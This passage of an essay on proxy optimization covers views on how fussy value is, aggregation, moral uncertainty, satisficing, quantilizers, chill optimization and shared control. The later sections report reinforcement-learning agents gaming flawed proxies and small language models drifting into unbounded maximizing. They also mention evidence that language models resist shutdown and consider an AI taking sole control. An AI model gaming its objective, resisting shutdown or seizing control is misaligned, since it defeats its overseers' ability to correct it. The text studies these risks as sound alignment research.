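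They suggest a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. One bad factor is then enough to ruin the result. If the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02. With N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is

E[V] = (1/2)^N

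For five factors this is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034.

This model extends the xy case from the world of happiness and beauty to more factors, so it provides what P4 requires. But Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the model more than they argue for it, and the result depends heavily on assumptions they chose for convenience. The table shows the results for five factors under different assumptions. A future counts as mostly great if it has at least half the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile.

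| The five factors | Average value | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, anywhere from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Always equal to each other, anywhere from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, anywhere from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.59 | about 95% |
| Independent, anywhere from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 62% |

On the first row's assumptions, value is fussy, at just under the 1 percent mark. The second row might be closer to the truth if a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would also tend to get population ethics and the nature of wellbeing right. The third would be right if, as people who expect an easy utopia believe, wealth and freedom brought every factor close to its best value by default. Multiplying the factors therefore isn't enough to make mostly-great futures rare. The factors must also vary widely and be uncorrelated, and the model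 assumes both without showing either.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give two analogies. The first is personal wealth, which has roughly the distribution one would expect from multiplying several factors, but wealth is only a means to other things. The second is that a person who has everything except good mental health, or who suffers chronic pain, may be closer to a median life than to the best ones. That is plausible, and it suggests that the parts of a good life don't simply add up. But if chronic pain lowered one factor to 0.03, their way of measuring value would imply that the person should welcome a 4 percent chance of a perfect life and a 96 percent chance of immediate death. Few people in chronic pain would agree, so the analogy supports something between a sum and a product of the factors.

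The examples of moral error have a similar weakness. Some people would welcome what Yudkowsky's first two minds produce, and someone who cares only about experience would likewise welcome the blissful machines and have no reason to mind identical lives. The long list of possible mistakes therefore draws on many moral views, and any one view may have far fewer factors. With two independent factors instead of five, about 16 percent of futures would be mostly great.

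A reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, raises two objections. One is that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. This is right. If one of the five factors could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average future would be worth exactly as much as extinction. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely.

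The other objection is that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. The expected product of the factors does fall below 10^−20 once there are 67 of them. But the best feasible future is defined as a percentile, and with that many factors it would be worth only about 10^−18. The average future would have a few thousandths of that value, and most of that average would come from a few very lucky futures. So the model makes mostly-great futures extremely rare, but it doesn't imply that improving the future is astronomically more important than surviving.

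### When value is linear in resources

In the rest of their argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill start from kinds of moral view rather than particular mistakes. They sort these views by how the maximum value a civilization could achieve grows with its resources, and ask which kinds are easygoing.

On a linear view, the future has to be enormous to be mostly great. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. This step is hard to dispute if value is linear.

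Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the civilization would have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. On a linear view, each parcel of resources can be valued separately at a large enough scale. Some arrangement of matter then produces the most value per unit, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement could be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. If nearly all other arrangements produce less than half as much value per unit, a universe full of free and happy people could still miss most of the possible value.

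Whether moderately good futures come close to the best ones depends on how value per unit of resources is distributed across different uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the distribution is fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest. They point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and that some experiences seem vastly better than others. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes might be worth ten years of life, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

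This evidence is thin. Wealth and citations aren't good in themselves, and the survey measured the intensity of experiences in ordinary human brains, not the value per unit of resources of minds that a future civilization might design. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if an arrangement's value is the product of how well it does on many dimensions, the distribution of value will be fat-tailed. This step therefore depends partly on the multiplicative model, which they have illustrated but not established. They are surely right that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are worth essentially nothing, but that doesn't show that happy people are far below the best use.

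They think the argument is fairly robust because even someone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect a fat-tailed one. Whether this supports their conclusion depends on which value is held fixed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the best use is twice as good as an ordinary happy society and a 10 percent chance that it is a million times as good. If the best use is set at 1 in both cases, the ordinary society has an expected value of 0.45 and a 90 percent chance of being at least half as good as the best. If the ordinary society is set at 1, the best use has an expected value of about 100,000, so the ordinary society looks almost worthless by comparison. Uncertainty about the tail therefore gives a strong reason to look for better uses of resources, but it doesn't make it likely that the ordinary society falls far short of the best.

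### Where the limit applies

A bound on value makes a view easygoing only if a civilization from Earth could get close to the bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole. But the universe is much larger than the part we can see, and it probably contains a vast number of other civilizations. Humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range, a smooth bounded value function is almost linear.

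For example, let one common-sense utopia be one unit of good, and suppose a universe with t units in total is worth

f(t) = t/(1 + t)

If we are alone, common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and a civilization around all 10^22 stars is worth almost exactly 1, so common-sense utopia is right at the mostly-great threshold. If other civilizations already provide 10^30 units, then under the same function common-sense utopia adds only 10^−22 as much value as the larger civilization would, the same fraction as on a linear view.

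The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on an empirical claim about distant civilizations. This dependence is also why critics dislike this kind of bound. If someone with this view learned that happy aliens exist, too far away for us ever to affect, they should switch from refusing the gamble on common-sense utopia to accepting it at almost any odds.

To avoid this, the bound can apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that following such a view can mean choosing the option that is worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 units, and humanity has two options.

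- Option A adds 5 units in either case, so the total is 5 or 15.
- Option B adds 16 units if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the total is 16 or 6.

Option B makes the universe more likely to exceed any given level of value. But if a gain of d units counts as d/(1 + d) and a loss of d units counts as −d/(1 + d), A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.07. Someone who applies this scoring to humanity's own record would therefore choose A. This is a serious problem for an impartial view, but less of one for people who think harm we cause matters more than harm we fail to outweigh.

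### Adding up the good and the bad

Even a low limit on humanity's contribution doesn't guarantee an easygoing view. A future will contain some bad things as well as good ones, and it matters whether they are combined before or after the bound takes effect. With g units of good, b units of bad and a function f that levels off in both directions, the two methods are:

- Separate aggregation: V = f(g) + f(−b)
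- Joint aggregation: V = f(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and nothing bad. If f(t) = t/(1 + |t|), separate aggregation gives the first future 0.41 and joint aggregation gives it 0.90. Both give the second future 0.83, so the first future is better only under joint aggregation. The next table applies the same function to larger futures, where one unit is still one common-sense utopia's worth of good, or an equal amount of bad.

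| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of good, nothing bad | 50% | 50% |
| 10^22 units of good, nothing bad | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10^22 units of good, one of bad | 50% | practically 100% |
| 10^22 units of good, 100 of bad | 1% | practically 100% |
| 6 × 10^21 units of good, 4 × 10^21 of bad | practically 0% | practically 100% |

On the separate view, spending one part in 10^22 of resources on bad things is enough to bring a universe of flourishing down to the threshold. This would be like spending four millionths of a cent out of today's total wealth of about $400 trillion. The view is fussy because it requires a future with almost nothing bad in it. If the disvalue of bad things has no limit, an even smaller amount could cancel all the good.

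Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation the more natural method, but it too has a strange consequence. A small society with one unit of good and a hundredth of a unit of bad scores 49 percent, nearly as much as if nothing in it were bad. If there were 10^22 exact copies of that society, the proportion of good to bad would be the same, but the score would drop to practically zero, because both the good and the bad would have reached their limits. It is hard to believe that repeating a wonderful society makes it worthless. Someone who started out with easygoing intuitions would therefore have good reason to give up separate aggregation and prefer either joint aggregation or no bound at all.

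The objections to joint aggregation therefore matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think joint aggregation is the only plausibly easygoing view, but they raise two problems with it besides the one about the rest of the universe.

The first is what they call scale-tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of horrors offset millions of galaxies of flourishing, so that the total is as good as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star then makes the whole future mostly great. This seems wrong, but not every easygoing view has to accept it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One extra utopia hardly changes the average across millions of galaxies, so the total stays close to zero. A future in which a tenth of lives were as bad as the rest were good would still have 80 percent of the value of a perfect one.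 But Ng's view has no limit on average wellbeing. If the best possible minds could be a thousand times happier than ordinary happy people, a future of ordinary happy people would achieve a thousandth of the possible value, however many of them there were.

The second problem is that the view may favour human extinction. If good has a limit and bad doesn't, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. With Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figure of −10,000 for the worst feasible future, extinction would be better than a gamble between the best and worst futures if the chance of the worst were above about one in 10,000. The separate view without a lower limit, which they consider perhaps the least implausible bounded view, has the same problem in a more severe form, because even a future full of good things can be worse than extinction if a small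 proportion of things in it are bad. Restoring a limit on badness doesn't help much, because adding enormous suffering to a world close to that limit would then make it hardly any worse.

Only a narrow range of impartial views is easygoing, and every view in that range has unattractive implications. But the alternatives have unattractive implications too, including the gamble that made linear value look absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoing views are a minority of the possible types, but this is weak evidence about how likely they are to be true, since the number of types depends on how one divides them up.

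### Acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who can't decide between these views might expect the uncertainty to favour a middling answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that it depends on how one compares the stakes across views. They imagine a person who gives equal credence to three views, with these values:

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
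| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging across each row gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, so it is mostly great. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, which the views themselves don't require. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the assumption because it implies that when astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, people would have had to give the unbounded view vastly less weight in every ordinary decision.

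They think a more plausible method is to match the views where those views seem to agree. The unbounded view and the one bounded only above treat suffering the same way, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This multiplies everything in the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views already match on good futures. On this scale, common-sense utopia has only 0.03 percent of the value of the best future.

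The choice of method can reverse a decision. A cautious option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future. With equal stakes, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one −333, far worse than extinction. With the matched scale, the cautious option scores 167 and the ambitious one 1,667. Under a third method, which equalizes how much each view's values vary across possible outcomes, the cautious option scores only slightly higher.

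Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have more influence than their probability alone would suggest, at least in choices between options better than extinction. Beckstead and Thomas argue for a similar result, that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility and gives reckless theories any credence must be reckless too. They present this as a puzzle for that way of handling uncertainty, but it could equally be a reason to abandon it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a reply on behalf of bounded views. Before knowing what the world was like, a proponent of an unbounded view would have traded away influence over worlds like ours for more influence over worlds where far more value was possible, so perhaps the unbounded view should have little influence here.

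None of these methods makes P4 more likely to be true, but they can require someone who thinks P4 is probably false to act as though it were true.

### Where the best state lies if value is fussy

A fussy view of the kinds that Moorhouse and MacAskill defend puts y, the truly best state, among the extreme states. On a linear view, y is a universe in which someone has rebuilt billions of galaxies into copies of whatever arrangement produces the most value. This looks a lot like the universe of Yudkowsky's first imagined mind, though the linear view may favour a different experience. On a bounded view that counts good and bad separately, y can be small and even recognizable, but it must be free of bad things to a degree that no society has ever approached. (There are exceptions. Some environmentalists might think that the best future leaves nearly all of the universe as it is, which would be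 a narrow target but a familiar state.)

On a linear view, V(x) can be a tiny fraction of V(y) even if x, the proxy's optimum, is common-sense utopia. P4 is then true of almost any outcome that people could foresee, including ones that would delight everyone alive. Moorhouse warns against taking a small fraction to mean a barren or hollow future. A world with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history. If the proxy's optimum is common-sense utopia and not a universe of paperclips, the loss in P4 is a missed opportunity that only a fussy view would regard as serious.

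On a linear view, staying among familiar states therefore gives up nearly all the possible value. But nobody has ever been able to check the arrangement that is best on this view, and a proxy trained on present-day judgments could easily rank the wrong one highest. Even so, someone who holds the linear view and maximizes expected value should prefer an optimizer that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding y, and otherwise produces nothing of value, to one certain to produce common-sense utopia. This repeats the original gamble, except that the risk now comes from the proxy's errors.

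## Aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best

An optimizer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the best state is attractive only on a roughly linear view of value. People with satiable values have a strong reason to want an agent that stops at a moderate outcome. It is harder to say how to build such an agent, or how to make it stop at a good outcome.

### Stopping at a threshold

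The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best. If the couple tell their builder that a hundred square metres is enough, P1 fails, because he then has no reason to aim for the highest score.

Aiming for a good enough outcome also gives an agent no reason to avoid the extreme. If the target is at least a hundred square metres of floor space, an unheated shed of that size meets it, and so does one of ten thousand. In the example where happiness (x) and beauty (y) are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and the proxy counts only happiness, suppose an agent accepts any state with at least 3 units of happiness. The best state qualifies, but so do (3, 0) and the proxy's optimum, (4.25, 0). The agent may achieve anywhere from 45 to 100 percent of the possible value if V is x + y, and anywhere from 0 to 100 percent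 if V is xy.

In Simon's account, people consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. They rarely choose a strange option, because the options they think of first are usually ordinary. A machine might search in a completely different order and come to a strange option first, so a threshold for "good enough" would not protect anyone by itself.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer. It might do so because maximizing is a very effective way to get above a threshold.

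An agent with a modest target can also behave in extreme ways if it tries to maximize the probability of meeting that target. A builder who wanted to be certain of reaching a hundred square metres might build far more in case someone measured wrongly, then lock out anyone who could knock part of it down.

Telling an agent to aim for a target does not ensure that it will treat it as one. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations, small language models that had to keep a quantity within a range often did so for a while and then began to increase it without limit.

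### Choosing at random from the best few percent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as a more careful form of satisficing. It needs a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

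For example, the builder could collect 10,000 plans that local architects might draw, rank them by floor area, and pick one at random from the largest hundred. Most of those hundred would probably have windows and a road. Taylor's idea also answers the objection about building a maximizer, as long as people in the base distribution rarely hand their decisions to one.

The guarantee follows from a simple fact. Picking from the top fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, then

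expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose q is 0.01 and the base distribution has an expected harm of one in a million, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most one in ten thousand. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1 percent. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the expected harm stays at one in a million. The developers do not need to know which actions are harmful or what the harm would be.

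The larger version of the railway example had a million ordinary states, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and one worthless state with a perfect proxy score.

| Fraction q | Probability of the worthless state | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.855 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.899 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.891 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 0.810 |
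| 0.000001 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Over a wide range of q, the quantilizer does almost as well as an agent that maximizes V itself, which would get 0.9. The danger also grows predictably, since halving q at most doubles the probability of the worthless state. By comparison, doubling the power of the Boltzmann optimizer from 50 to 100 raised that probability from 0.7 percent to 66 percent.

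Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any method that multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q. The guarantee depends on choosing actions at random. *When to use quantilization* explains that if an agent instead adds a bonus for familiar actions to the proxy and takes the single action with the highest combined score, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. With a continuous range of actions, the expected harm then has no limit.

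### What the guarantee assumes about the proxy's errors

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Let k be the most by which the proxy overrates the base distribution's actions on average. If the proxy never underrates an action, then

expected V ≥ expected U − k/q

where both expectations are for the quantilizer. The formula shows how to choose q. If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the best guarantee comes from setting q to about 0.0015 when k is one in a million and about 0.05 when k is one in a thousand. Once k reaches 0.45, the best choice is q = 1, which means copying the base distribution.

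The answer changes with what people know about the errors.

| Possible errors in the proxy | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never underrates, may overrate by any amount | Quantilize |
| Overrates by at most c, may underrate by any amount | Maximize or imitate, depending on c and k |
| May overrate or underrate by any amount | Imitate |

In the second case, maximizing the proxy guarantees a V within c of the highest proxy score, much like the bound for a proxy whose error is small everywhere. A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker than the better of the two alternatives' guarantees.

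Hidden benefits are a problem in the third row because they can conceal hidden losses. Suppose q is 0.01, the top 1 percent of actions each do 99 points of hidden damage, and all the others do 1 point of hidden good. The proxy's average error is then zero, so k is zero and the base distribution looks perfectly safe. But a quantilizer picks only from the top 1 percent, so it does 99 points of hidden damage every time. Ordinary behaviour may well have hidden benefits of this kind. Some habits keep a workplace friendly, for example, but nobody would think to include them in a score.

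The post *when to use quantilization* suggests that this third case is the right model for a general, autonomous task, because an action's effects, good or bad, may spread through the whole future. Quantilizing might still suit a narrower task, but only if doing somewhat better than a human is enough, the proxy and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and the agent doesn't make large benefits that nobody had noticed less frequent. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

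### A test in three simple games

Carey also trained quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed proxies. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this against the true score. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

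Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers got better true scores than these agents in each environment.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but those with larger q were hardly better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. These results are less favourable than the paper's abstract, which reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines. They also differ from the theory, which provides a guarantee only for pinball.

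The amount of data may be part of the explanation. The top 1 percent is about 38 examples for the hopping demonstrations but about four for pinball. An agent that imitates four games is unlikely to learn pinball, however good those games were. A smaller q selects better behaviour but leaves fewer examples of it, so a developer who can only collect demonstrations may have too few examples to use the q that is best in theory.

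### Unsafe base distributions and repeated choices

The bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. If its expected harm is one in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a bound of 1, which does not rule out a guaranteed catastrophe. People's actions might be fairly safe on average but dangerous near the top of a ranking. An AI trading stocks to make money could use the behaviour of human traders as its base distribution, but the most profitable 1 percent of trades probably includes a disproportionate amount of fraud and reckless bets.

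MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes a thousand separate choices, each with an expected harm of one in a million under the base distribution. Imitation has a total expected harm of about one in a thousand, while the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is one in ten, rising to 1 after ten thousand choices.

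Quantilizing each step of a plan separately can make harm much more likely than quantilizing once over whole plans. If a dangerous plan has three steps, and people take each one independently one time in a thousand, they complete the plan one time in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 may take each step 10 percent of the time and complete the plan one time in a thousand, a million times as often as people do. Quantilizing once over whole plans would limit the multiplier to 100, so the agent would complete the plan at most one time in ten million.

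But the agent would then be choosing from the top 1 percent of complete plans that people might carry out, and such a plan could be much less impressive than one where every step is in the top 1 percent. The agent would also need a base distribution that gives sensible probabilities to long plans. A distribution that predicts people well one step at a time may not predict a whole career well, because small errors build up.

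### What moderation costs

In the cancer example, a quantilizer that starts from what surgeons do would almost certainly not dissolve anyone in acid, but it wouldn't invent the laser treatment either. The limit on how much it can raise an action's probability applies to very good actions as well as terrible ones. If people would find the best future by chance once in 10^30 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10^28 tries.

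Whether this matters depends on how quickly value levels off. Suppose a trillion units of some good are available, and a quantilizer's plan typically yields 10,000 of them.

| Value of x units | Share of the best achievable value |
|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x/1,000) | 99.995% |
| log(1 + x) | 33% |
| √x | 0.01% |
| x | 0.000001% |

Choosing the moderate plan loses almost none of the possible value on the satiable view in the first row, but nearly all of it on the linear view. The plan also loses nearly all the value in the third row, even though value is concave there.

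These figures assume that the moderate plan is harmless and supplies everything people need. A quantilizer is more likely than a simple threshold to preserve goods that the proxy omits, provided that ordinary plans preserve them. For example, human architects put windows in large houses even when no one scores them for it. This protection weakens as q gets smaller, because the architects of the very largest houses are more likely to have saved money on windows.

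### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a different kind of restraint, called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let an agent optimize it while they watch whether true value is rising or falling. If it starts to fall, they stop the agent, look for a better proxy and start again. They need only an overall sense of whether the world is getting better or worse, and don't have to measure true value or know everything it depends on.

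In the world of happiness and beauty, people watching the agent move from (3, 3) would stop it at about (3.58, 3). They would then have 99 percent of the achievable value, even though the proxy ignores beauty.

The result depends on people noticing the decline in time. If they react only when happiness reaches 4.2, V has already dropped from 6 to 4.9. Neth warns that the effects of optimizing a proxy may be delayed, and that it is hard to tell which way something complex is heading when some of its parts can't be measured. In the example, people adopted a proxy because they couldn't measure beauty, so they may be slow to notice its decline. In the model, the world can also return to (3.58, 3) as easily as it left, but real losses, such as a demolished old town or an extinct species, may be permanent.

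People also need to know why V is falling. An agent may be doing good while a natural disaster or a hostile group does more harm, and stopping the agent would then make matters worse. Unrelated improvements could also hide the damage an agent does, so that people let it continue. Neth considers the strategy plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may keep a policy going after everyone has seen it fail.

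For AI, the strategy also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks that making an AI accept being switched off is arguably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

Chill optimization does not guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, since V may fall from the first step. It also works better against gradual decline than sudden disaster. In the railway example, nobody would see V falling before the trains crashed. A quantilizer limits the chance of such a crash but does not specifically address a slow decline that ordinary plans also cause. A cautious developer might want both methods, along with early stopping based on a known limit to the proxy's error.

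### Why anyone would want a less optimized future

Carlsmith asks how, apart from considerations such as moral uncertainty, a less optimized future could be desirable, since "less optimized" seems to just mean "worse". If "optimized" means high in V, then a less optimized future is worse, and nobody has a reason to prefer it. But an agent optimizes U, and optimizing U harder can lower V. In the table for the railway example, reducing q from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the pressure on U and lowers V from 0.899 to almost zero.

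Uncertainty about V itself also favors aiming for a good enough outcome. Suppose people are undecided between three value functions, each equally likely to be right, and the best state under each is worthless under the other two. A moderate state has 80 percent of the best value under all three. Choosing an extreme state that is best under only one function has an expected value of about 33 percent of the best, compared with 80 percent for the moderate state.

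An agent that represented this uncertainty correctly would choose the moderate state even while fully maximizing expected value, so developers wouldn't need to make it less ambitious. Limiting its ambition becomes useful when developers can't trust the agent's estimate of how wrong its proxy might be, for instance because the value functions it considers don't include the correct one.

Whether this reasoning favors moderation depends on the value functions and on how bad a mistake would be. If all three functions were linear, and the moderate state had only a hundred-millionth of the best value on each, picking one and maximizing it would be far better in expectation. But if the wrong optimum is as bad as the right one is good, maximizing is worthwhile only if the chance of having picked the right function is above about one half. So the case for a less optimized future requires either a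 moderate state that is good by most plausible standards or a real danger of outcomes worse than extinction.

### Sharing control

Another way to avoid maximizing a single proxy is to divide control of the world's resources among agents or groups with different values. Suppose a value system gives R units of resources the value

V = 1 − e^(−R/r)

where r is a thousandth of all the resources there are. The table compares it with a linear one.

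| Share of resources | Satiable value secured | Linear value secured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.995% | 1% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 50% |

A hundred groups with different satiable values could each get practically everything they want from 1 percent of the resources, so they would have little reason to gamble that share for more.

The first row matters as much as the fourth. A group with no share gets nothing, even if a small share would easily satisfy it. Carlsmith points out that a future divided among agents that want paperclips, staples and thumbtacks may be no better for people than one with paperclips alone, though he doubts that agents who have to live with one another would necessarily divide up the universe like this. Sharing control helps people with a given set of values only if some control goes to an agent that acts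 on those values, or at least cares how well things go according to them.

It can also protect against errors in the proxy. Suppose each AI that developers train has a 10 percent chance of having the right values and otherwise produces nothing worthwhile. If a single AI controls everything, the expected value is 10 percent. If twenty AIs each control 5 percent, and their errors are independent, there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one has the right values. One is enough for the satiable value system above, so its expected value rises to about 88 percent. For a linear value system, the expected value stays at 10 percent.

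Independence is a strong assumption, as it was for ensembles of reward models. Twenty AIs trained on similar data by similar methods might all have the same fault, and then dividing control among them would be no better than giving it all to one. The calculation also assumes that the other nineteen do no harm. If some fill their shares with suffering, the whole future could be worthless on a view that counts good and bad separately.

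### Trade between value systems

Groups that share control can also trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines how likely people are to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. A narrow target can be easy to hit when someone aims at it. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

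According to the essay, most people are unlikely to come to aim at the same thing. People today agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want better medicine. With more power to optimize, they would design increasingly different lives, and each might think the other's design was getting worse. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. This divergence is an instance of P3, with one person's values as the proxy for another's.

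Trade requires less agreement. Suppose most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and the minority would give up only about one part in 20 billion. Advanced AI might make such bargains easier to find, negotiate and enforce.

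Groups with different values can sometimes do better than splitting resources between them. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If these beings were 90 percent as good as the ideal on each view, each group would get 90 percent of the possible value, compared with 50 percent from an equal split.

Forethought thinks that linear views are unlikely to gain much in this way, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific and useless to the others. A small difference in values may leave less room for compromise than a large one. For example, two people who worship different gods both care about worship but can't share it, while either could probably strike a good bargain with an environmentalist.

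People with linear views would then get roughly the share of resources they started with. That share could be small, since few people may hold linear views today. As people become extremely rich, they satisfy their other wants and spend more on the things whose value to them levels off most slowly. For some this will be other people's wellbeing, but others may want to own more galaxies than a rival or fill them with shrines to themselves. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return, so great wealth doesn't reliably lead to altruism.

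Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. Bob loses whether or not he complies. On views that count good and bad separately, carrying out such threats with even a tiny fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose the most to those who do.

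The essay concludes that if some groups do carry out threats, trade is likely to lead to a mostly-great future only on a bounded view that adds up good and bad before applying the limit and doesn't give bad things much more weight than good things. If society can prevent threats, trade is also likely to lead to such a future on the other bounded views, but not on linear views. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

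Satiable value levels off once a view has enough resources, which supports setting aside a small fraction of all resources for views that are easy to satisfy. Doing so would leave almost as much for the other views and could give many of the easily satisfied ones a near-best future. It would be a sensible precaution for people who don't know which view is right.

All of this assumes that several parties have something to bargain with. If one person or AI takes control of everything, the others have nothing to offer, and the outcome depends on that agent's values. Majority rule can also exclude a minority by banning something the majority doesn't care about but the minority values above all else.

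The timing of a bargain also matters. Many people have some wants that a modest amount of resources would satisfy and others that are closer to linear in resources. If they bargained today, they might get most of what they want just by satisfying the first kind. Once everyone is rich enough to have satisfied the first kind, they will bargain over the second, and there will be much less room for an agreement that nearly satisfies them all.
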